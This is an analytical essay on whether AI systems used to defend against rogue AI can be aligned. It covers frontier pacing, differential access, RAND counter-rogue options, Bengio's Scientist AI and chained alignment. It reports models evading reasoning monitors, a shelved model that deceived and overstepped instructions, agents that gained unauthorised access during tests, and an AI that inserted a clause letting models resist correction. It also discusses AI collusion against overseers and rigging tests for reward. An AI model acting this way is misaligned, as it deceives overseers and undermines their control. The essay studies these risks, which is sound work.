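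There is some evidence that this has started. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff. As the Chinese news site iFeng reported, METR estimated that the company's models had been improving 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. Their gains on an internal index rose from about 15 points a year to about 29. The 95% confidence interval for the speedup is 1.5 to 2.8, and other assumptions about the difficulty of the test questions give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guessed that by October 2026 AI accounted for about 80% of the extra speed. It ruled out faster growth in computing power as the explanation, but the public version of its report omits the evidence.

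Lifland and colleagues belong to the AI Futures Project, which wrote the AI 2027 scenario that Buterin answered. They calculate from METR's figures that AI alone is speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even in their most aggressive forecast, such a speedup had less than a 4% chance of happening by November.

They now all think a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down a lot. They mean AI good enough that a company would rather rely on its AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. They also put the chance that AI will outdo top experts at virtually everything before 2028 at between 35% and 65%. If both happen on that schedule, the second will follow the first in less than a year. They don't think companies are on track to align the superhuman researcher. If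 companies fail to align it, the most capable AI would move further ahead while the best trusted one stayed roughly where it was.

The forecast relies heavily on METR's report. But one of the group's simpler methods assumes progress continues at its recent rate, without accelerating further, and still predicts the superhuman researcher by the end of 2027. Another extrapolates from the speed-up that AI company staff say they get from AI, and predicts it in mid-2028. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a survey of reactions to METR's report, covers many sceptics as well as Paul Christiano, who thinks AIs could take over within 6 to 12 months.

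### Is six months long enough?

Yudkowsky objected to Drexler that stronger systems would follow the weak ones within six months. A commenter under Barak's post thought even six months could be "enough time to win a war", imagining AI going from the level of the brilliant mathematician John von Neumann to superintelligence in that time. The commenter gave AI perhaps a 55% chance of being able to keep improving itself through better software alone, but thought this wouldn't make its rise arbitrarily fast.

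Six months is plenty of time for some defensive work. Hugging Face reconstructed its break-in within hours, and an operator can cut the power to a data centre in minutes. But the war has to begin near the start of the six months, while the rogue is still only as clever as a very clever person. If it hides until the fifth month, the defenders have one month to fight something much stronger. They also need trusted AI that is good enough to fight with from the start, and the objection is that they won't have it.

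Barak doubts that there will be a clear gap between when safe helpers arrive and when dangerous agents do. He was arguing against a plan to build an AI that is expert at AI research, have it solve alignment, and only then deploy powerful systems. He expects capabilities to improve unevenly and many developers to deploy AI as they go. He thinks that by the time a superhuman safety researcher exists, AI will already be deeply embedded in society, including in uses that could cause huge harm.

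Without a clear interval, defenders can't count on a quiet period to prepare. But if many developers improve AI gradually, no rogue is likely to be far ahead of everyone else's systems. The greatest danger to defenders is a sudden leap by one laboratory, which Barak considers unlikely and the AI Futures Project fears.

Barak also gives a reason why defences can lag much further behind than the defenders' models do. Researchers knew in 1996 that MD5, a method of making digital fingerprints for files, had weaknesses. Practical attacks appeared in 2004, and many systems were still using it in 2020. An AI that finds a flaw today, however capable it is, can't help a device that has no secure way to receive updates. Somebody has to install the means of updating it beforehand.

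### Giving defenders better access

One way to narrow the gap is to give defenders the strongest models earlier than everyone else, or with fewer restrictions. Supporters of this approach, called differential access, want developers to promote low-risk models widely, offer riskier ones to vetted security companies and researchers, and restrict the most dangerous to a very small group. In the strictest version, a government might keep a model to itself and use it to test other organisations' defences. A hospital, for example, would then receive a list of its weaknesses without getting access to the model.

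They argue that withholding hacking abilities from everyone hurts defenders more than attackers. Serious attackers can use open-weight models, steal better ones or build their own, while defenders who follow the rules don't have those abilities.

Anthropic used a version of this approach in November, when it announced one model as two products (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). Everyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology. Organisations doing beneficial work in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply to use Mythos. Anthropic announced both on the same day, so approved defenders got fuller access, not earlier access. Fuller access could solve the problem Hugging Face had when Anthropic's models refused to analyse the attack, but only for organisations approved before they need it.

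Many of the organisations most in need of protection couldn't use such access well. A small water company may have nobody who can run an AI security agent or judge its advice. Developers can partly get round this by giving access to organisations whose work protects others, such as the companies that write the water plants' software. Vetting is also slow and sometimes wrong, and each organisation given a less restricted model could misuse it or have it stolen.

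Differential access works best against people who misuse AI and against rogues that began as weaker, downloaded models. It can't give defenders a lead over a rogue copy of the model they are using. Against a rogue unreleased model, it helps only if the developer shares that model with defenders before testing is finished, and defenders would then be relying on a system that nobody yet has good reason to trust.

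### Making the next model wait

Slowing the frontier would also give defenders time to catch up. In September, Amodei (2026) called in *We Must Pace the Frontier* for slower capability gains "so that risk prevention has time to keep up". His November essay proposes that the developer of any frontier model with significantly greater capabilities be required to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to make future frontier models more capable. A government agency could extend the wait substantially.

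The wait would delay the new model's successor, but it wouldn't narrow the gap between defenders and the new model, which would already exist. Meanwhile, the developer could test the new model and, if the tests went well, use it to find and repair flaws in other people's software. People might also use a generation they already trust to help align the next one. Amodei expects AI to be among the best tools for defending against AI that others build carelessly or use maliciously, so in his view the time is most useful if the newest models can be trusted to help.

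Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimates that the proposed wait would delay the superhuman AI researcher by about two months if it began in January 2027 and applied to every improvement, however small. It would delay AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months. These are middle values from very wide ranges. In the example of the 5,000 water plants, where 2,000 were still open to attack when the rogue appeared, two more months would let the defenders secure another 1,000, and four months would let them secure all 2,000.

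Anthropic has so far committed only to a 14-day wait, as an experiment. Lifland estimates that this would delay the two milestones by about two and four weeks if the company kept to it throughout. The mathematician Olle Häggström finds the offer absurdly small. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, supposes that six more generations of Claude remain before Anthropic can no longer stop its AI, so the waits would total 84 days. Even that total is generous because it assumes no progress during the waits, when developers could continue their research with older models. He also objects that Amodei won't adopt the longer wait unless competitors do the same.

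The longer wait is risky if only American companies observe it. Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of 4 to 14 months. A five-month delay would use up most of the average lead and all of the shortest one. If a Chinese laboratory then produced a rogue AI, American defenders might have no lead over it.

Lifland and his colleagues, by contrast, think that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the United States' lead over China, so the slowdown would probably require an agreement with China. They want companies to pause AI research and development as soon as possible while governments negotiate that agreement. They support the waiting period as a first step, but would rather limit the computing power that companies can use for AI research. Amodei thinks a pause is neither feasible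 nor desirable, because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

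## Is a defender as hard to align as the AI it guards against?

Amodei hopes developers will use their newest models for defensive work while they wait to build the next ones. They can do that only if those models are trustworthy. The difficulty premise is that giving an AI a protective job doesn't make it easier to align. Developers train a defender with much the same methods as an office assistant, and either system may end up with the wrong aims.

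### Why defending may take dangerous abilities

A system that can stop a catastrophe can often cause one. An AI that can find and delete a rogue AI on any server could also delete a hospital's records. Owners can sometimes limit what a capable defender is permitted to do. An AI that designs vaccines doesn't need to control a laboratory, since people can examine each design and decide whether to make it. But a defender chasing a rogue AI through a network needs direct access to the servers.

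People may also be unable to follow a defender's reasoning. One common check is to read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, explains that the Anthropic team that studies the inside of models has become more worried about this check. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI found that its Astra models could evade monitors of their reasoning when researchers told them to. OpenAI has seen no sign of models hiding their reasoning in innocent-looking text, and thinks the risk may be largely limited to tasks that take little reasoning. That limit protects people less as models learn to solve harder problems without writing out their reasoning.

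Defence can also require speed, because an attacker won't wait while a person approves each defensive step. Owners who want a fast defender therefore have to let it act without approval, the kind of freedom that makes a misaligned AI dangerous.

### Hunting a rogue across the internet

*Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), a paper for the American research organisation RAND, considers what the United States could do quickly and alone against a rogue AI that had spread around the world. One option is to set off nuclear weapons in space so that the electromagnetic pulse damages electronics on the ground. Covering a tenth of the Earth's land would take about 150 detonations, and other nuclear powers might mistake them for an attack. Another option is to shut down the internet, which might contain the AI but wouldn't remove it. Vermeer thinks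 AI tools are more likely to work than either, though he calls them highly speculative.

He describes two such tools. "Digital vermin" would copy themselves onto any computer the rogue might use and fill it with useless calculations, leaving the rogue short of computing power. They would have to be good at breaking into computers and at rewriting themselves to survive there, but they wouldn't need to understand what people value, so they are probably the closest thing to a defender that nobody has to align.

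The defenders' builders would still want to get rid of them afterwards. Vermeer treats a kill switch as desirable but optional, because people fighting for survival may be willing to put off removing the defenders, and because the rogue AI might find the switch and use it. Programs that rewrite themselves could also lose the switch. If ten million copies are running and one in 100,000 has lost it, 100 copies will survive the shutdown command, and all their descendants may be immune to it.

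Vermeer's other tool, "hunter/killer AI", would track the rogue from system to system and delete it. It would need to be good at hacking, able to beat an adaptable opponent, and either under human control or aligned. He suspects the last two requirements are "mutually exclusive". A hunter without the rogue's independence might lose to it, and guardrails meant to keep the hunter under control might weaken it too much.

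The hunter would have a large advantage in computing power, because its owners could give it whole data centres, while a rogue may have to rely on hacked devices. Vermeer thinks this might make up for the restrictions, if capability in such a fight depends on computing power. But in the one trial that bears on this, a small model ran 66 agents at once to defend a simulated company, and most of them worked on the wrong tasks.

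Vermeer's argument has no experiment behind it, and it applies only to defenders that must pursue an intelligent opponent through other people's computers. He set out to consider narrow tools with little or no agency, but a tool that hunts successfully may need most of the agency he meant to leave out. For that kind of defender, the premise that it is as hard to align as the AI it guards against seems about right.

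### AIs that think about other minds

Yudkowsky goes beyond the premise that defender AIs are hard to align. In his exchange with Drexler, he argued that AIs built to spy on each other and detect each other's deceptions would be more dangerous than the AI he preferred, which would work only on a nanotechnology project and never think about AI design, its programmers or any other mind. He still expected both plans to fail.

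Its developers could then attach an alarm that went off whenever the AI began to reason about minds. If it went off, their safety assumptions would have failed and they should end the project. Yudkowsky warned against just blocking that line of thought and carrying on, because another would eventually escape detection. If the alarm catches each dangerous line of thought 95% of the time, it has about a 36% chance of catching twenty in a row.

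Such an alarm wouldn't work for an AI that guards against other AIs, because its job requires thinking about minds and deception, which would constantly set the alarm off. Its developers would have to tell whether the AI was studying deception to catch it or to use it.

A guard could also make a deal with the AI it is watching. Yudkowsky expects very intelligent AIs with different aims to see that they all gain by cooperating. Two of them might prefer an even chance of controlling the future to giving people time to switch both off. He argues that people couldn't join such a deal because they can't predict the AIs well enough to know which would keep their word.

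A commenter replied that AIs with unrelated aims have no more reason to ally with each other than with people, and that an AI partly aligned with people might side with them. Drexler objected that dismissing a promising approach requires something like a theorem, not general remarks about smart entities. Yudkowsky did not think anyone would find a proof. He accepted that some possible group of superintelligences would include one that betrays the rest, but doubted that people could produce such a group in time with current training methods.

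Nobody can test this on superintelligences yet. But Yudkowsky's contrast between the two kinds of AI matters less for the systems companies now build, because they learn from an enormous amount of human writing, including novels, court records and manuals on fraud. They have therefore learned a lot about deception before anyone uses them as guards, though training them to outwit an adversary may still make them better at deception. His warning also doesn't apply to a defender like the proof checker con-leche, which can check proofs without reasoning about anyone's motives.

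### A predictor without goals

Bengio thinks a guardrail must be at least as smart as the agent it monitors, but he rejects the premise that this makes it as hard to align. He wants to build a different kind of system at the same level of capability. Companies train models to imitate and please people, while his proposed Scientist AI would learn only to explain and predict.

In training, the system would look for explanations of what it observes. It would treat anything a person says or writes as evidence about that person, not as fact. If a thousand web pages claim that a pill cures cancer, one explanation is that it does, and another is that the people behind the pages sell the pill. The system would set out these explanations in a structured chain of thought, then answer questions with probabilities. It would keep no memory from one question to the next.

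To judge a proposed action, it could weigh the possible explanations for that action. In simplified form:

P(harm) = Σ P(explanation) × P(harm | explanation)

An agent might ask to copy a customer database to an outside server, calling it a backup. The Scientist AI might assign a 90% probability to this being true, with a 1% risk of harm if so, and a 10% probability to the agent stealing the data, with an 80% risk of harm. The total risk is 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.8, or 8.9%. If the owner's limit is 1%, the guardrail blocks the copy. The agent can't get the copy approved just by calling it a backup, because the Scientist AI treats that message as only one more piece of evidence.

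This could make alignment easier because a system without goals has no reason to deceive its developers. An agent trying to bring about some future result may behave well in tests so that its developers release it. The Scientist AI shouldn't learn to choose answers for their effects if training never rewards it for what happens after it answers. Developers would still have to define harm and make sure that no goals had formed by accident.

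So far, the design is much easier to describe than to test. When Bengio launched LawZero in June 2025, he had a research plan and a white paper. A convincing result would require a Scientist AI about as capable as the agents it judges, because the difficulty premise is about systems of equal capability.

Such a system could probably act fast enough as a guardrail, because the agent has to wait for its decision. If the guardrail needed a minute to judge each action, an agent that acted every 11 seconds, as the Hugging Face intruders did, would take more than six times as long to do the same work, but it couldn't do anything harmful while it waited.

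Speed matters more against a rogue that has already escaped, because it won't submit its actions to anyone for approval. People could ask the Scientist AI which of fifty responses was most likely to stop the rogue, then carry out the best one. To save time, they could write a program that asks the question, acts on the answer and repeats. The Scientist AI would still have no goals, but combined with the program it would act like an agent pursuing whatever goal the question expressed. If the question didn't mention hospitals, the combined system might cut off a hospital's network to remove one copy of the rogue.

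This is the weakest point of Bengio's reply. He hopes eventually to build safe agents on the Scientist AI, but those agents would need a separate safety argument. For now, his design is a promising answer to the difficulty premise for defenders that judge proposed actions, but a much less complete one for defenders that have to choose their own actions.

### People with short-term AI tools

Another way to avoid having to align a powerful agent is to leave the long-term planning to people. In *AI will change the world, but won't take it over* (2022), Barak and Edelman argued that people with help from AI might be able to compete with an AI that plans for itself. They imagine two competing firms, one with a human chief executive and AI engineers and advisers, and the other run entirely by AI.

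They call a goal short-term if people can judge the result on its own merits, as with a piece of software or a bridge design. A long-term goal, such as taking over the world, needs a strategy that nobody can assess with confidence until someone has carried it out. They accept that a powerful AI with long-term goals may exist, but argue that it could take over only if such AIs were also the only powerful ones in several key fields. Otherwise, people could use AI with short-term goals to keep up.

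Barak and Edelman doubt that superior intelligence helps as much with long-term plans as with short-term ones. They compare planning to weather forecasting, where a sophisticated model easily beats a simple one for the next few days but loses its advantage further ahead. They also cite test scores from the Swedish army, in which doctors scored about 1.2 standard deviations above average and chief executives of companies with at least 250 employees about 0.85, although the executives earned three times as much. If processing information quickly were the key to long-term decisions, they would expect companies to choose much higher-scoring leaders.

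They also thought long-term planning would be hard to train. Suppose each step of a plan has a 5% chance of leading to a dead end. A 10-step plan then succeeds about 60% of the time, but a 100-step plan succeeds only 0.6% of the time, so the AI has few successes to learn from. They therefore expected developers to keep training AI on short tasks.

An AI trained this way shouldn't learn to sacrifice one task for a later one. Barak and Edelman give the example of an AI programmer that also writes the tests for its own future work. It could plant a faulty test, accept a low reward for it, and collect easy rewards afterwards. But if training rewarded each task separately, it would have no reason to. They concede in a footnote that long-term goals could still arise by accident, but they think preventing this is easier than aligning an AI designed to care about the distant future.

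Readers found gaps in the argument. One pointed out that an AI needs only a single long-term strategy that people can't match, so a general tendency towards diminishing returns isn't enough. Another said scientists also depend on long-term plans. For example, the mathematician Richard Hamilton outlined a way to prove the Poincaré conjecture long before anyone knew it would work, and Grigori Perelman later completed the proof. The Swedish scores also only compare people with other people, so they are weak evidence about an AI far outside the human range.

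Some of the essay is also out of date. In 2022, reinforcement learning, which rewards a system for good results, had done little outside games and other simple settings. Companies now use it to train agents that work for hours at a time.

A bigger problem is that an AI can do serious harm without any long-term goal. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were trying to pass a test. After Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during security evaluations, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) blamed poor operational security and two faults in the models: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. A defender told to keep intruders out of one network could have both faults.

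A fight with a rogue might also end too quickly for human strategy to matter. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest takeover of AISI's hardest test network took a little over five hours, and people can easily judge whether such a takeover has succeeded. That makes it a short-term goal in Barak and Edelman's sense, the kind of work where they expect AI to have its greatest advantage over people. In such a fight, defenders would have to trust the short-term AI to act without them.

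Their proposal is more convincing for work done in advance. They suggest using short-term AI to write far more software with formal proofs of security, which AI has since begun to do. People can choose what to protect and check each result before using it, so they need a capable tool but don't have to trust it with a plan of its own.

### Each generation aligning the next

Developers might also build up to an aligned frontier defender in small steps. Each trusted model would help to train and test a slightly more capable successor, as in the chains of overseers that Engels and colleagues studied.

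Whether this works depends on how many flaws pass from one generation to the next. Let F be the number of serious flaws in a model, s the number that each of these leaves in its successor on average, and b the number of new flaws that each generation adds:

F(next) = s × F(current) + b

If each generation adds one new flaw and half the old ones survive, the number of flaws settles at 2. If 90% survive, it settles at 10. But if flawed models introduce extra flaws into their successors, so that each old flaw leads to an average of 1.1 flaws in the next generation, the number keeps growing. Starting from a flawless model, there would be about 16 flaws after ten generations and 57 after twenty. Small steps are not enough. Each generation must also remove old flaws faster than those flaws cause extra ones, even as the models become harder to check.

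AI can already help to reduce some alignment failures. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, used Claude Opus 4.8 to build automated researchers that each worked on one failure at a time, such as deception or flattery. Each automated researcher searched the literature, proposed a training method, applied it to a model for about 30 minutes and used the scores to improve the method. The best methods significantly reduced all ten failures studied, while largely preserving the models' abilities. The improvements carried over to a benchmark the automated researchers hadn't used, to longer conversations designed to reveal bad behaviour, and to models up to 4.7 times as large.

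Chen and colleagues also gave 28 experienced human researchers up to eight hours to devise methods for the same benchmarks. Their methods did worse than the best automated ones, and giving the automated researchers human ideas to start from didn't help. This is good evidence that AI can speed up alignment work when people have a reliable way to score the results. Anthropic's *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026) also describes an earlier experiment in which Claude looked for effective ways to use weak models to supervise the training of stronger ones.

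But the failures nobody knows how to measure are the most likely to pass down the chain. Chen and colleagues chose failures with public benchmarks partly because this was safer. Where success depends on fallible human judgement, an automated researcher's mistakes can go unnoticed.

Flaws can also survive attempts to remove them. Developers often train a new model on answers written by an existing one. Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, studied traits that Google's Gemini acquired at this stage, including confusion about the date and a tendency to commit blackmail in a highly contrived test. Deleting the training examples that show a trait is often surprisingly ineffective at removing it.

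Engels and Nanda traced both traits largely to the teacher. For some small sets of questions, using another teacher's answers removed the traits, but leaving the questions out did not. They don't know exactly which examples pass a trait on after filtering. A developer could therefore inspect the training data, remove everything that looks bad and still produce a model with the teacher's faults. Good behaviour can pass down in the same way, and Engels and Nanda note that once developers get a teacher to behave as they want, they can transfer that behaviour to later models more easily.

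An AI that helps with alignment might also alter the work. Lundqvist (2026), in *Ryan Lundqvist's Shortform*, describes using Claude Opus 5.5 to write training documents meant to make a model accept correction even in extreme cases. Claude added an unrequested exception that let a model refuse to carry out a change it found abhorrent. The trained model never consented to objectionable retraining, though the same technique worked for other unusual beliefs. When Lundqvist pressed for a reason, Claude replied that it had probably copied a common idea.

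This is one user's account, which he himself calls highly anecdotal. He suspects that Claude underperforms on tasks it doesn't like, but an ordinary drafting mistake would explain the result just as well. Either way, he investigated only because his experiment had failed. If the exception had affected something he wasn't testing, it could have reached the next model.

### Does alignment get harder as models improve?

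Recent models may be better aligned than the argument so far suggests. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (evhub, 2025), a post adapted from a document for Anthropic's staff, describes most language models of the time as "pretty well aligned". Its author would probably have chosen what Claude 3 Opus would want after full reflection over what a typical person would, but was still seriously worried about future models.

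Alignment shows no clear trend from one generation to the next. In OpenAI's evaluations, GPT-6 Astra was less likely overall to violate security and safety restrictions than the weaker GPT-5.6 Sol. This shows that a more capable model can behave better, but it doesn't show that alignment has become easier, because OpenAI may have worked harder on Astra's alignment.

The next model did not continue the improvement. OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but cancelled it in late September. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) quotes the company's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, as saying the model showed high levels of deception. It was also willing to go beyond what people had asked without checking back for directions. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) reported that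 the model had been expected to be a major improvement, especially at handling tasks without human help.

That is the ability a fast-acting defender needs most, so the case gives some support to the premise that a defender is as hard to align as the AI it guards against. One model isn't enough to tell whether greater independence or some other problem in training caused the deception. OpenAI's tests caught the problem before release, which is encouraging for developers who want to improve defenders one generation at a time, but the tests could catch it only because the model misbehaved while researchers were looking.

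How hard a model is to align depends on the training method as well as the model's capability. In *Teaching Claude Why*, published in May 2026, Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic trained older Claude models to advise people on ethical dilemmas. The models' own misbehaviour on a test of fictional dilemmas fell to about zero, although giving advice is very different from facing the dilemma oneself. Training on cases that resembled the test also improved test scores, but not results on separate audits.

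A developer who trained a defender on simulated break-ins could make the same mistake. The defender might learn to behave well in simulations without learning why it should, and then behave differently in a real emergency. Teaching it the reasons might work better. Anthropic has found that this method can carry over to new situations, but Kutasov and colleagues' results come from older models. Lindsey wrote in December that alignment training still often carries over poorly, and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

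### Average behaviour and rare failures

Figures for average behaviour can hide the failures that matter most in a defender. Suppose an older model misbehaves on one task in 1,000, and one in 1,000 of those cases could do serious harm. That makes one dangerous case per million tasks. A newer model misbehaves on only one task in 5,000, but because it is more capable, one in 50 of those cases could do serious harm. That makes one dangerous case per 250,000 tasks, four times the older model's rate, even though the newer model misbehaves a fifth as often.

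Rare failures are also hard to rule out. To be 95% confident that a defender fails less than once in 10,000 actions, its developers need about 30,000 independent tests without a failure. Even then, a defender that acts as quickly as the agents at Hugging Face did on their busiest day could fail about every 31 hours, and a real opponent would try to make it fail sooner.

Some of the most important tests are too dangerous to run. *Giving AIs safe motivations* (Carlsmith, 2025) defines "dangerous inputs" as situations in which an AI could succeed in going rogue. Carlsmith wants AIs to behave well on these inputs too, and his plan begins by getting them to follow instructions on safe ones. Developers can check behaviour on safe inputs repeatedly. But they can't safely test an AI by giving it a real chance to take over, and it may recognise a fake one.

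How often a defender faces such a situation depends on its job. A hunter that holds the passwords to thousands of computers could go rogue at almost any moment. If the same model only reads attack records and writes reports for staff, the worst it can do is mislead them, and they can check its reports against the records. Its developers would need much stronger evidence of alignment before using it as a hunter, even though it is equally capable in both jobs.
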